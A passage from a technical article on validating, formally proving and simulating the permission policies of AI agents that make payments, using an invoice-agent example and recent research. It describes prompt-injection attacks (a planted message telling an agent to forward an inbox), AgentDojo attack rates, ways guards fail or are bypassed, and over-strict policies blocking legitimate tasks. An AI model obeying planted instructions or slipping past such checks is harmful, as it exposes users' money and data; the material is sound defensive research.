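R5  error    if max_per_payment_usd > max_per_day_usd
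R6  warning  if max_payments_per_hour
                * min(max_per_payment_usd, human_approval_above_usd)
                > max_per_day_usd
```

| Rule | Draft | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no recipients listed | Fires | Silent |
| R2: simulation off | Fires | Silent |
| R3: no daily limit | Fires | Silent |
| R4: approval out of reach | Fires ($1,000 ≥ $500) | Silent ($200 < $500) |
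| R5: one payment exceeds the day's limit | Can't evaluate | Silent ($500 ≤ $2,000) |
| R6: an hour's unreviewed payments exceed the day's limit | Can't evaluate | Fires ($12,000 > $2,000) |

R1 is an error whichever way the engine interprets an empty list, because the company wants neither result.

R5 and R6 need a daily limit to compare with, and the draft has none. If the programmer represents the missing limit as infinity, both rules pass even though the draft sets no limit. The validator should count a rule it can't evaluate as a failure, as OpenClaw does with settings it can't read.

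R6 fires on the corrected version, and the warning is accurate because the agent can spend the whole daily budget well within an hour. Lowering the hourly limit to five payments would stop the warning, since 5 × $200 is $1,000. But if the company pays all its invoices on Friday morning, it may prefer to keep the higher limit and record why it accepted the warning.

### How accurate checkers are

If someone writes a checker's rules while looking at one faulty file, the checker will find the faults in that file. To measure how well the checker works, researchers need configurations that other people wrote and a separate judgment of what is wrong with them.

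*CatchBench* (2026) tested a scanner made of five simple rules on 1,187 agent configurations, where the task was to identify capabilities that a configuration grants beyond what the agent needs. The scanner found 91 percent of them. That is less impressive than it sounds, because flagging every capability finds 100 percent. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of alarms that are correct:

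F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The scanner scored 0.654, against 0.601 for flagging everything. The calculated precision is about 51 percent for the scanner and 43 percent for flagging everything, so roughly half of the scanner's alarms were false. A language model judge scored slightly higher, at 0.695 against the scanner's 0.648 on the 1,182 configurations that both assessed. In the reference answers, a capability counted as excessive when two other language models both classified it that way, so the scores measure agreement with those models, not observed harm.

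*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger sample of 2,660 setups for AI coding agents in public repositories. In 409 of them (15.4 percent), the settings either left the version of an outside tool package unspecified or approved broad categories of commands in advance. Most of the repositories advertise agent tools, so the rate may not apply to private companies.

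To verify the scanner, they wrote a second program that applied the same rules independently. It confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings it could settle, or 98.7 percent. But this agreement showed only that the two programs were consistent with each other, and they shared a mistake. Both treated blanket permission to run `find`, a command that searches for files, as permission to run anything, because `find` has an option that launches other programs. Claude Code, the coding agent, doesn't extend a blanket approval to that option. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings.

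One of the researchers also reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with the study's labels 93.3 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 70.7 percent on the disputed cases, which a language model had decided. Kapner and colleagues did not measure how many dangerous settings the scanner missed, so the study gives no detection rate.

*Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (2023) is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are long out of date. It compared a validator based on language models with Ctest, which runs a program's own tests under the new settings. The validator took 10 to 70 seconds per file, compared with 20 to 230 minutes for Ctest. It also found slightly more of the real misconfigurations, partly because existing tests didn't exercise every setting. But it could not detect errors that depended on the surrounding environment, and better models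 still have this problem if the information isn't in the file.

### What the file doesn't contain

A validator can't check whether a configuration matches what the owner intended. R1 reports no problem with a list of 12 entries, even if they belong to a thief instead of the company's vendors. If somebody enters a daily limit of $20,000 instead of $2,000, R3 and R5 still pass, and R6 stops firing because $12,000 is now below the limit, so the incorrect file gets a cleaner report than the correct one. The company can catch this error by keeping the intended limit in a second file, under someone else's control, and having the validator compare the two. The comparison catches slips, but not an intended limit that was wrong to begin with.

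Code outside a configuration file can also change what the file means. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) presents a checker for structural faults in agent configurations, such as a missing "terminate" tool, which an agent uses to end its work. In 42 tests with planted faults, the checker found every fault and raised no false alarms. On real files from public repositories, only 54 percent of its alarms were correct when it read the configuration alone. When it also read the accompanying Python code, that share rose to between 96 and 100 percent, on samples of 50 and 175. Many of the false alarms had arisen because the code supplied what the configuration left out.

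Code can also leave a rule in the configuration with no effect. txfence's basic policy fields include no daily limit, so the invoice company might add one as a "temporal rule", which tracks spending over a period. According to txfence's reference documentation, the engine evaluates such rules only if the developer also supplies an event store, a record of past actions. The event store is an optional argument, the fifteenth of 16, in the call that starts the agent. If the developer leaves it out, the $2,000 limit stays in the file but is not enforced.

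The relevant settings may even belong to separate programs. *Analyzing Configuration Dependencies of File Systems* (2025) examined real bugs in two Linux file systems and found dependencies between parameters that users set through different utilities. The invoice company has the same problem if its bank's payment limits are on a website that the validator doesn't read.

A check can also become outdated when settings move. OpenClaw used to keep its approval settings in a file called `exec-approvals.json`, and newer versions keep them in a database. OpenClaw's built-in checks now read the new location, but a company's homemade script that still reads an old copy of the file could keep reporting no problems, based on settings the agent no longer uses.

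Finally, the engine may use a different policy from the one the validator read. In txfence, the validator checks whichever policy object the developer passes to it, while each request to carry out an action supplies its own policy. A program could therefore validate the corrected configuration and then submit payments under the draft. txfence can compute an identifier for a policy, so a developer could log it at validation and with each payment, then investigate any payment where the two differ.

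## Proofs about every request a policy permits

A validator finds only the mistakes that somebody thought to list. With formal proof, someone states a property, and a program searches all possible requests for one that breaks it.

### From rules to formulas

The program is usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which determines whether any values for the unknowns in a formula make the formula true. The "theories" are its built-in rules for numbers, text and other kinds of data.

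The policy has to become a formula first. In a language that has both permissions and prohibitions, such as Cedar, the translation is

permit(a) = (some permission matches a) ∧ (no prohibition matches a),

where *a* is an unknown action. To check whether every permitted action has a property Q, the analyst asks the solver about the opposite case:

permit(a) ∧ ¬Q(a),

where ¬ means "not". If some values satisfy this formula, they are a counterexample. If no values can satisfy it, the solver answers "unsatisfiable", and that answer is a proof that every permitted action has the property. On hard formulas a solver may also run out of time and return neither.

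The solver can rule out many actions at once without trying each one. For example, if a formula requires an amount to be both at most 500 and more than 500, the solver can rule out every amount in one step. This makes the method useful for a payment agent, where the recipient can be any string of text and testing every case is impossible.

### Two queries about the invoice agent

Let *r* be the recipient of a payment, *x* the amount in dollars, *d* the total already paid that day, and *n* the number of payments in the past hour. Let *h* be true if a person has approved the payment, and *m* true if a simulation of it found nothing wrong. V is the set of 12 vendors. If the engine skips an empty list, as AESP does, the two configurations let a payment through under these conditions:

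Draft = (x ≤ 500) ∧ (n < 60) ∧ (x ≤ 1000 ∨ h)

Corrected = (r ∈ V) ∧ (x ≤ 500) ∧ (n < 60) ∧ (d + x ≤ 2000) ∧ (x ≤ 200 ∨ h) ∧ m

The first query is whether any payment can reach a recipient outside the 12 vendors. For the draft, the formula is Draft ∧ (r ∉ V). The draft's conditions don't restrict the recipient, so the solver can pick any recipient outside V and return, for example, a $500 payment without approval. The formula for the corrected version, Corrected ∧ (r ∉ V), is unsatisfiable because it requires *r* to be both inside and outside V.

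The second query is whether the new version permits anything that the old one refused:

New ∧ ¬Old

If this is unsatisfiable, the change removes actions from the permitted set or leaves it as it was. Otherwise the change is a loosening, and the counterexample is one of the actions it adds. A payment that the draft refuses must be over $500, or come after 60 others in the hour, or be over $1,000 without approval. The corrected version refuses all of these too, so replacing the draft with it is a tightening. Going back to the draft is a loosening, and one counterexample is a $300 payment to vendor_01 that nobody has approved. (Like the earlier argument about switched-off checks, this comparison holds the running totals fixed.)

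The answers change if the engine treats an empty list as permission for nobody, as Chainlink's does. The draft's formula is then simply "false".

| Query | Empty list permits everyone | Empty list permits nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Can the draft pay a non-vendor? | Yes: $500 to a stranger | No |
| Can the corrected version pay a non-vendor? | No | No |
| Does the corrected version permit anything the draft refuses? | No | Yes: $100 to vendor_01 |
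| Does the draft permit anything the corrected version refuses? | Yes: $300 to vendor_01 without approval | No |

In the right-hand column, the draft passes the vendor check because it permits no payments, and the correction counts as a loosening. Both columns contain valid proofs about the same two files. Whoever translates the configuration into formulas has to know which column describes the real engine.

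### Amazon's analysis of cloud permissions

Amazon developed this kind of analysis for cloud computing, where customers write policies specifying who may use which files and machines. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) presents Zelkova, a tool that translates AWS policies into formulas, compares what different policies allow and verifies their properties. The underlying problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

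All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) promotes Zelkova mainly by contrasting it with ordinary checkers. Zelkova's results can cover all requests to a resource because they rest on proofs instead of heuristics or pattern matching. According to *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, a talk on the tool, Zelkova also underlies a feature that stops customers from accidentally making their stored files public.

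Zelkova had to work with an existing policy language, but Amazon later designed a new one, Cedar, with analysis in mind. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that turns Cedar policies into logical formulas. The encoding is decidable, so an algorithm can always reach an answer. It is sound, so if the analysis finds no difference between two policies, there is none. It is also complete, so every difference the analysis reports is real.

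Cedar lets users belong to teams and teams belong to other teams, but a team can't contain itself. The analysis needs this rule to be complete. Without it, the solver could return an impossible "counterexample" in which teams A and B belong to each other. Stating the rule for all teams would have made the problem undecidable, so the compiler states it only for the finitely many teams, users and other entities that the policy's expressions refer to. At the time of publication, Cutler and colleagues had proved soundness and completeness on paper and were working on a machine-checked version.

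In one example, a to-do application lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and a separate rule forbids interns to create lists. Somebody merges the two rules into one that excludes interns from both actions. The solver compares the old and new versions and returns a counterexample, an intern named Aaron who could see his own lists under the old rules but can't under the new one. In three sample applications, the median time to translate and solve such a comparison was between 45 and 134 milliseconds. Those applications are small, so the times don't show how the method would perform on thousands of rules.

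Cedar ignores any rule that raises an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). If the rule is a prohibition, ignoring it can let a request through. Suppose the invoice company forbids payments to vendors whose record has `fraud_alert` set to true, and some records lack that field. Reading the missing field raises an error, so Cedar ignores the prohibition, and another rule may permit the payment.

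Cedar's validator catches this mistake by requiring the rule to check first that the field exists. The obvious repair is to forbid the payment when the field exists and is true. That version never raises an error, but it still permits payments to vendors whose records lack the field. A solver would find the gap if somebody checked whether the policy permits any payment to a vendor with no `fraud_alert` field.

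### Comparing policies while an agent works

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating an agent's language model as an untrusted actor, because nobody can guarantee its decisions in advance. The same concern applies when a language model also writes the policy.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with the problem by putting a solver between the model's proposed policy and the one in force. A language model reads the user's task and writes a policy that permits only the tool calls the task seems to need. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. The solver then runs the second query from the invoice example on each update, one tool at a time. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

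A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion in every other case. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval. A change that removes some calls and adds others counts as an expansion, as it should. If the invoice company swaps vendor_07 for a new vendor_13, its list still has 12 entries, but the agent can now pay somebody it couldn't pay before.

In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack, which is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack user, the model restricts posting to that user, which is a narrowing. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the model follows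 it and proposes permission to send email, the solver classifies the update as an expansion, so the update can't take effect unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent. In that test, the system approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's verdicts blocked nothing and the result measures how well the language model wrote policies. Most of the reduction came from the first policy, which lowered the rate to 2.5 percent without any updates. Rejecting every expansion gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings, and human review of the first policy and each expansion reduced the rate to zero.

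Only 6 percent of the updates were expansions, so a person would have had few requests to review. The guarantee is only that the permitted set can't grow between approvals, so if the first policy was too broad, it can stay too broad.

### Repairing a policy until no counterexample remains

A company can also do the solving before deployment and then freeze the policy. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a language model draft rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and records of earlier attacks. Each proposed call reaches the policy as a list of facts with a limited number of possible values, such as whether the call sends data outside the company and where each argument came from. For each safety requirement, the solver looks for a combination of facts *f* and a decision *v* that satisfy

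Domain(f) ∧ Policy(f, v) ∧ ¬Safe(f, v).

In each query, the solver looks for a possible set of facts for which the policy gives a decision that breaks the requirement. If it finds such a case, the case goes back to the model, which revises the rules. The policy is ready only when no query has a solution, and administrators confirm it before it goes live.

For the invoice agent, a requirement might be that the engine never permits a payment to an account number that came from untrusted text. A draft rule that checks the source of the recipient's name but not the source of the account number would fail. The solver would return a case with a trusted name, an untrusted account number and the decision "allow", and the model would add the missing condition.

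The proof covers every combination of facts, but its guarantee holds only if the facts are correct. ActGov computes most of them from structured data and uses a language model to determine some, including where an argument came from. If the model labels an attacker's account number as coming from the user's instructions, the verified policy can permit the payment. This is still better than letting the model decide whether to pay, because the model only has to choose from a short list of labels.

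Zhang and colleagues held back half of the AgentDojo attacks for testing. None of these succeeded against the system with any of four language models, compared with 3 to 7 percent without a defense. At most 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark where agents legitimately have to follow instructions from third parties. The experiments don't compare the whole system with a version that lacks the solver, so they can't show how many attacks were blocked because of the proofs.

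The policy also blocked useful work. With the DeepSeek model and no attack under way, task completion on AgentDojo fell from 87.8 to 75.5 percent. Completion fell much further when Zhang and colleagues applied the policy from one benchmark to the other. The AgentDojo policy let no attacks through on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10 percent of its tasks there, down from 76.7 percent without a defense. A safety requirement specifies only what a policy must refuse, so a policy that refuses nearly everything satisfies it. To rule out such a policy, someone also has to specify what must be permitted.

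### From written instructions to policy code

Companies usually write their requirements in ordinary language, in a manual or in the agent's instructions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a way to translate such texts into Cedar. A language model writes the rules. A set of programs checks them for syntax errors, references to things that don't exist, contradictions, and vacuous rules, and a language model judges whether they match the original text. Both kinds of check return corrections to the model that writes the rules.

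The programmatic checks run without a statement of what the company wants, which limits what they can find. A rule that permits payments of up to $500 to anyone would pass them because it has valid syntax, contradicts nothing and isn't vacuous. Only the second critic could flag it, and that critic doesn't produce proofs.

Mondl and colleagues tried the method on Hong and colleagues' written policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues had coded 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their own Cedar rules, some of which came from Hong and colleagues' code rather than the written policy. The Cedar rules blocked 167 (55.7 percent) of the 300 runs of ordinary tasks that had already passed the hand-coded guardrails.

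They read this as evidence of broader coverage, and it may be. But the score counts blocked runs, whether or not blocking them was right. The rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in that group that tried to write to a record. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing. The block rate would be the same whether the recorded agents skipped those steps or the translation was too strict for any agent to update a record. Mondl and colleagues, who work at Sondera, the company that released the enforcement software, warn that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch protection off altogether.

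AutoCedar adds the missing statement of what to permit. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, fix a target before any model writes the final policy. The target consists of floors, which are sets of requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which are limits that it must not exceed. For each kind of request, the policy's permitted set has to lie between the two:

floor ⊆ permitted set ⊆ ceiling.

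The requirements let a policy either permit or deny requests between the floor and the ceiling. For the invoice agent, the floor could contain payments of up to $200 to the 12 vendors within the daily limit, and the ceiling could be everything the corrected configuration permits. The draft would then permit requests beyond the ceiling if the engine skips empty lists, and deny payments in the floor if an empty list blocks everyone.

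A language model splits the requirements document into single conditions and expresses each one in Cedar. A reviewer, either a person or another model, sees each condition in plain English next to the sentence it came from and approves or rejects it. The program then combines the approved conditions into the target, so nobody has to write the floors and ceilings directly. In the paper's running example, band members and the producer may download an album's tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The embargo condition therefore becomes part of both the band's floor and the producer's floor.

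Next, a model writes a candidate policy and the solver compares it with the target. If the candidate breaks a ceiling, the model receives the counterexample and is told to tighten the policy. If the candidate misses a floor, the model is told to loosen it. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule by hand, the solver returned a counterexample in which a producer downloads an embargoed track.

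The paper's two headline results measure different things. In the first, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks, usually within two or three attempts. Each task came with a target, so this result shows that the system can satisfy a target, but not that it can work out the right one. On a subset of 100 tasks, a model that saw the target but had only one attempt passed 84. Feedback from the solver's ordinary messages raised that to 94, and the more specific instructions raised it to 100.

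The second test is closer to what a company would need. It used 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy that the system didn't see. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89.0 percent). When the same language model wrote policies directly, it matched the reference in 132 cases (66.0 percent). The measure is demanding because the solver checks every request, and a single one permitted or refused in error counts as a failure.

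### When a proved policy is wrong

The standard objection to formal analysis is that a proof is only as good as the property being proved and the model of the system. AutoCedar's second test can be used to estimate how often the property is wrong. AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and each provably met its own target, but 19 of them, nearly one in ten, still differed from the reference. In 17 of the 19, a floor included requests that the reference denies, so the target itself required the policy to permit too much. The rate could be higher in practice, because a language model wrote the requirements from structured specifications and, as Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge, they were more explicit than real documents.

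Their main answer is to have someone review the target. Judging one condition beside its source sentence is easier than judging a whole policy, but they haven't yet tested how well people do it. In a study with 14 participants, AutoCedar's policy was preferred to the directly written one in 82 of 98 answers, but choosing the policy that looks better for a given request doesn't show that a reviewer would have noticed any of the 17 faulty floors.

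Tracing each condition to a sentence helps most after somebody notices a mistake. If a reviewer decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this album, the system rewrites that condition, keeps the other approvals and checks the new policy against the whole revised target. Tracing can't recover a requirement that nobody wrote down. AutoCedar also sets no floor or ceiling for actions that the document doesn't mention. If the invoice agent had a refund tool and the manual didn't mention refunds, a stray rule permitting them would pass every check. The company could catch this with one more query that checks whether the policy permits any tool other than `pay`.

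Amazon had the same difficulty with its cloud customers. *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020), a talk about a service built on Zelkova, lists "getting users to specify correctness" among the struggles of bringing the service to market. The service gives customers a compact summary of who has access, so they can spot a problem without first having to state a property. The test for loosening doesn't require a stated property either, because it uses the old policy as the standard, but it therefore accepts any mistakes carried over from that policy.

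If the company copies V from the configuration file, the corrected vendor query will pass no matter whose accounts are on the list. Like the validator's intended daily limit, V has to come from a separate record.

The model of the system can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. Cutler and colleagues give an example of the latter. A developer replaces two rules, one for each of two actions, with a single rule covering both, and the solver proves the two versions equivalent. Somebody then adds a new action and files it under one of the two original actions. The combined rule now permits the new action but the separate rules wouldn't, although nobody has edited a policy since the proof. A company that adds tools to an agent should rerun its proofs even when the policy files haven't changed.

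The engine may also differ from the formal model used in the proofs. Cedar's developers proved their theorems about a formal model of the language and used random testing to compare it with the software that customers run. The testing found nearly two dozen bugs. This testing is a good reason to trust Cedar more than an engine without it, but the match between the model and the software has still only been tested, rather than proved.

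Finally, a proof covers only what the formulas include. Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so the day's total *d* must come from other software, and the proof of the $2,000 limit holds only if that total is accurate. The formulas also identify the recipient only by a label. If a fraudster persuades the company to change the bank details stored under vendor_01, the next payment goes to the fraudster, even though the policy, the query and the proof are unchanged.

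## What simulating an action shows, and what is lost when it is disabled

Unlike a proof, which covers a whole policy, simulation checks one proposed action at a time. It can catch harmful effects that the proof's formulas leave out.

### One payment, before and after

The method is easiest to follow on a blockchain, because anyone can copy the public ledger and run a transaction on the copy. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a guard that takes a snapshot of such a copy, executes the agent's proposed calls there, reads the effects and restores the snapshot. The effects include changes in the wallet's balances, the amount each payee actually received, and any allowance left behind, which is a standing permission for someone else to take money from the wallet. The guard compares these effects with its policy and either refuses or signs the real transaction.

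Suppose the invoice company pays from a blockchain wallet, using a token whose contract deducts a fee from each transfer. The agent proposes a $180 payment to vendor_07 and a second call that it copied from a tampered payment page.

| What the engine checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Recipient of the payment | vendor_07, which is on the allow-list |
| Amount of the payment | $180, below the $200 approval threshold |
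| Company's balance in the simulation | Falls by $180 |
| Vendor's balance in the simulation | Rises by only $108 |
| Permissions after the simulation | A stranger may take up to $50,000 later |

A check of the payment's recipient and amount would approve it. Only the simulation reveals the missing $72 and the stranger's allowance.

The engine also needs a rule for judging what the simulation reveals. Ghosh's guard refuses any allowance to an untrusted party, and it limits losses with

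L ≤ sV + f,

where L is the value that left the wallet without reaching an approved payee or coming back as another asset, V is the value sent out minus payments to approved payees, s is 3 percent and f is $25. Here L and V are both $72, so the limit is 0.03 × 72 + 25 = $27.16, and the guard refuses. The same rule would accept a hidden fee of up to about $25.77 on every invoice. Ghosh chose these values for a test wallet holding about $1.85 million, and a company that pays $180 invoices would need a much smaller f.

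Some simulations don't report balances. In txfence, the basic simulation shows whether the transaction would fail and estimates its fee. The deeper version, run through an outside service called Tenderly, also records internal calls and state changes. A configuration with `simulation: on` could be using either one.

A company can't copy its bank's ledger, so an agent that pays through a bank needs a model of the relevant facts instead. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes such a model for office work. The system keeps a graph of an organization's contacts, documents and projects. It translates each proposed action into changes to the graph, applies them to a copy and checks the result against seven rules. In one example, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is restricted to human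 resources and management, but neither its name nor the agent's instructions indicate this. The simulated graph shows that the engineer would receive a file they aren't allowed to have, so the system blocks the action.

The system made the right decision in 93.0 percent of cases, compared with 68.8 percent for a checker that looked only at content. Wu and Gong describe the conditions as favorable because their graph already contained the facts needed for each decision. The invoice company would need a reliable record of which bank account belongs to which vendor.

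### Why operators turn simulation off

One reason to disable simulation is delay. Ghosh's guard took a median of 163 milliseconds per decision and at most about half a second, with the copied blockchain on the same machine. A remote service would add network time. The delay hardly matters for invoices, but it might for an agent that trades on small price differences. Using an outside simulator also means relying on another supplier, possibly paying another bill, and having outages the company can't control.

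False refusals are probably harder to tolerate. Ghosh put 200 random, legitimate-looking transactions through the guard in five sessions, and 183 passed. Four of the 17 refusals were correct, because the agent was trying to withdraw more than the wallet held. The other 13 blocked legitimate transactions, about one in every 15. Nine of those 13 occurred because ordinary fees and trading costs had used up the session's loss budget. In a second run, market prices drifted away from the guard's fixed reference prices, and only 155 transactions passed.

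An operator can reduce such refusals by logging the simulator's verdicts for a while without enforcing them, then adjusting the limits. Turning simulation off is quicker, but it also stops the correct refusals.

### What to do when the simulator fails

The setting `requireSimulation: true` makes txfence reject any action whose simulation it can't complete. txfence also has an optional circuit breaker, described in its *Failure Taxonomy*, which stops simulation calls when the connection to the blockchain keeps failing. With both in use, an outage stops the agent, and someone may be tempted to set `requireSimulation` to `false` until the outage ends.

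Failing open would be a mistake for the invoice company, which loses little if a supplier waits a few hours. It would also let an attacker bypass the check by overloading the simulator. If a payment can't wait, the engine can send it to a person with a clear note that it wasn't simulated. Otherwise the reviewer may assume that it passed the simulation.

Some products use another control as the fallback. The agent wallet described in MetaMask's *Outflow policy* limits how much value can leave in 24 hours, and it calculates each transaction's value by simulation. For transactions the wallet can't simulate, MetaMask tells users to rely on their allow-lists. This works only if a list restricts transactions, and an empty one may not, as described earlier. MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes a "Beast Mode" for users who want fewer interruptions. It keeps the scan for malicious transactions but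 has neither the 24-hour limit nor the allow-lists that would serve as a fallback.

A successful simulation can also become out of date while a person decides whether to approve the action. In txfence, approval comes after simulation, and an optional time limit, for example 30 seconds, forces a new simulation if signing takes longer. A reviewer who takes ten minutes would exceed a 30-second limit. The company should simulate again after approval and ask the reviewer to look again only if the effects have changed.

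After a refusal, the agent may try something else. In *ChainClaw* (2026), simulation is mandatory, and an unsafe result sends the agent back to make a new plan. Replanning helps when the agent has made an honest mistake, but it also gives a manipulated agent repeated attempts to find a harmful action that passes. txfence can count failed simulations over a period and require approval when there are too many.

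### What simulation missed in a test of 2,130 signed payments

Even a simulation that works every time tests only one use of what the agent signs. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much that leaves out.

In the paper's opening example, a buyer tells an agent to pay a coffee shop at most $25 by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit, a message that creates an allowance, naming the shop, the right amount and a Friday deadline. Simulating the permit shows no change in any balance. But the deadline applies only to submitting the permit, and the resulting allowance never expires. A thief who steals the shop's key a year later can still send the $25 to any address.

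You and colleagues call the buyer's limits on payee, token, blockchain, total and time period a mandate. Let M be the set of transfer sequences that the mandate allows, and A(σ) the set that somebody holding the signed object σ could cause. The object respects the mandate if

A(σ) ⊆ M.

Simulation tests whether one member of A(σ), the intended payment, belongs to M.

They generated 2,130 such objects, which they call artifacts, from 25 classes of correct and faulty payment requests. They tested each artifact against a mandate with a cap between $1 and $500 and an expiry between one hour and seven days. On a local blockchain, they ran 62,979 attack programs, mostly against the original code of widely used payment contracts, to attempt misuse such as submitting an artifact early, spending an allowance late or using an artifact twice. An artifact counted as unauthorized if any program moved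 money outside the mandate. In total, 1,680 artifacts were unauthorized and 450 were authorized.

| Check | What it examines | Unauthorized artifacts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The intended payment | 840 of 1,680 (50.0%) |
| Simulation with leftover allowances | The same, plus permissions left behind | 630 of 1,680 (37.5%) |
| Displayed facts | Payee, amount, token and blockchain | 570 of 1,680 (33.9%) |
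| Displayed facts with expiry | The same, plus the displayed deadline | 295 of 1,680 (17.6%) |
| Policy guard | Approved addresses, amount, token, blockchain and no unlimited allowances | 646 of 1,680 (38.5%) |
| Type allow-list | Facts and expiry, for kinds of artifact that can respect a mandate | 175 of 1,680 (10.4%) |
| x402 verifier, honest requirements | Agreement with terms taken from the mandate | 120 of 780 (15.4%) |
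| x402 verifier, merchant's requirements | Agreement with terms the merchant wrote | 690 of 780 (88.5%) |

x402 is a protocol for payments over the web, and its verifier applies to only some of the artifacts. The last two rows differ only in who wrote the terms. If a dishonest merchant writes them, a payment to the wrong address can agree with them perfectly.

The extra allowance check stopped another 210 unauthorized artifacts. It also refused 60 harmless artifacts, which gave an allowance to a shared contract that can move money only after the owner signs again. The policy guard wrongly refused 108 of the 450 authorized artifacts.

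Many of the failures come from permissions that remain valid after the action. One permit named the right payee and an amount equal to the mandate's cap, 285.09 USDC. Simulation, the policy guard and the check of facts and expiry all accepted it. An attack program submitted the permit immediately, waited until 30 days after the mandate had expired, and then moved the full amount to the attacker's address.

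Deadlines cause a different failure. Simulation accepted all 150 artifacts that remained valid after the mandate expired, because it ran each payment at the earliest valid moment, when the payment was still within the mandate. Checking for leftover allowances didn't help, because these artifacts left none.

Simulating one payment also reveals little about repeated payments or about larger amounts that the holder may choose to collect. If the invoice agent's $180 payment times out and the agent signs a second authorization, each one looks correct alone, but a vendor holding both can collect $360. Simulation accepted all 30 artifacts of this kind. It also accepted payments with an inflated maximum, because the simulated merchant took only the agreed price. The decimals mistake described earlier can make an exact payment a trillion times too large, in which case it fails for lack of funds, but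 the same mistake in a maximum lets the holder take the whole balance.

### How much protection disappears

Simulation still stopped 840 unauthorized artifacts, including all 420 with a look-alike payee, the wrong token or the wrong blockchain. The other checks determine how many of the 840 would get through without it. Comparing the displayed facts and expiry also stops those 420. However, simulation stopped all 90 artifacts that became valid before the mandate's period began, and this comparison misses all of them.

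Checking facts and expiry alone accepted 295 unauthorized artifacts. Based on the counts for each class, we can roughly estimate that adding simulation would reduce this to between 150 and 205, so disabling it would let 90 to 145 more through. The two checks' errors overlap only partly, which is a good reason to keep both.

None of these percentages is a rate from real-world use. You et al. chose the faults and generated 30 artifacts for each fault class and each type of payment it applies to, and they say that nobody has measured how often agents or merchants produce each fault. The percentages depend heavily on the mix of faults. For example, without the 180 look-alike payees, the same simulator would have accepted 840 of 1,500 artifacts, or 56 percent. The results are better evidence of which faults a check can miss than of how often it would miss them in real use.

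The researchers' own checker, Closure, calculates who could receive money, how much in total and during what period, and requires all of this to be within the mandate. It accepted none of the unauthorized artifacts and refused none of the authorized ones, with a median time of at most 12 microseconds for each type. This result calls for some caution because the researchers wrote both the checker and the attack programs. A separate random tester found violations in 49 of the 56 unauthorized artifacts it tried, and none in any that Closure accepted. Closure also treats an ordinary transfer as executing as soon as the wallet sends it, but in practice the transfer can wait, and it has no expiry.

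### When the state changes after the check

You et al. studied what a signed artifact permits under fixed contract code. But the code, prices and fees can change between the simulation and the real transaction, so txfence attaches the warning `state_may_diverge` to every simulation result.

In one of Ghosh's attacks, the owner of a token sets its transfer fee to zero before the check and raises it to between 30 and 90 percent before the payment executes. The wallet sends exactly the simulated amount, but the payee receives as little as a tenth of it. Simulation with policy checks missed all 50 attacks that depended on such a change. It prevented 57.9 percent of the suite's 140 harmful scenarios, while a static allow-list prevented 71.4 percent, partly because most of the attacks used unfamiliar contracts. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defense.

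Ghosh proposes having the wallet check the result while the transaction executes. If the vendor's balance rises by less than the required amount, the wallet cancels the whole transaction, including the payment. With these checks, none of the 50 attacks made a profit. The checks added a median of about 41,000 units of gas, the measure of computing work that blockchain users pay for. Ghosh estimates that this costs about $0.10 to $3, depending on the price of gas.

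A simulation that shows no problems can also mislead a reviewer. Ghosh asked a language model to judge transactions with and without the simulated effects. In five cases, an attacker replaced a contract's code after the check. The model approved two of these without the simulated effects and all five with them. Five cases are very few, but the mistake is easy to understand because the simulation had shown the contract behaving properly.

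State changes are common, though most may be harmless. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, reran real transactions from September 2025 on slightly older states of two blockchains. The estimated gas changed for 46.0 percent of transactions on Base and 13.9 percent on Ethereum. These figures measure how sensitive transactions are to timing, but not how often anyone loses money.

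Refusing every action after any change would therefore stop a lot of legitimate work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) distinguishes checking a record's version from checking the facts that make an action permissible. If somebody corrects vendor_07's phone number after the simulation, a version check blocks the payment. Checking the bank account number at the moment of payment lets the payment through, but still stops a payment to a substituted account.

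### The invoice agent with simulation on and off

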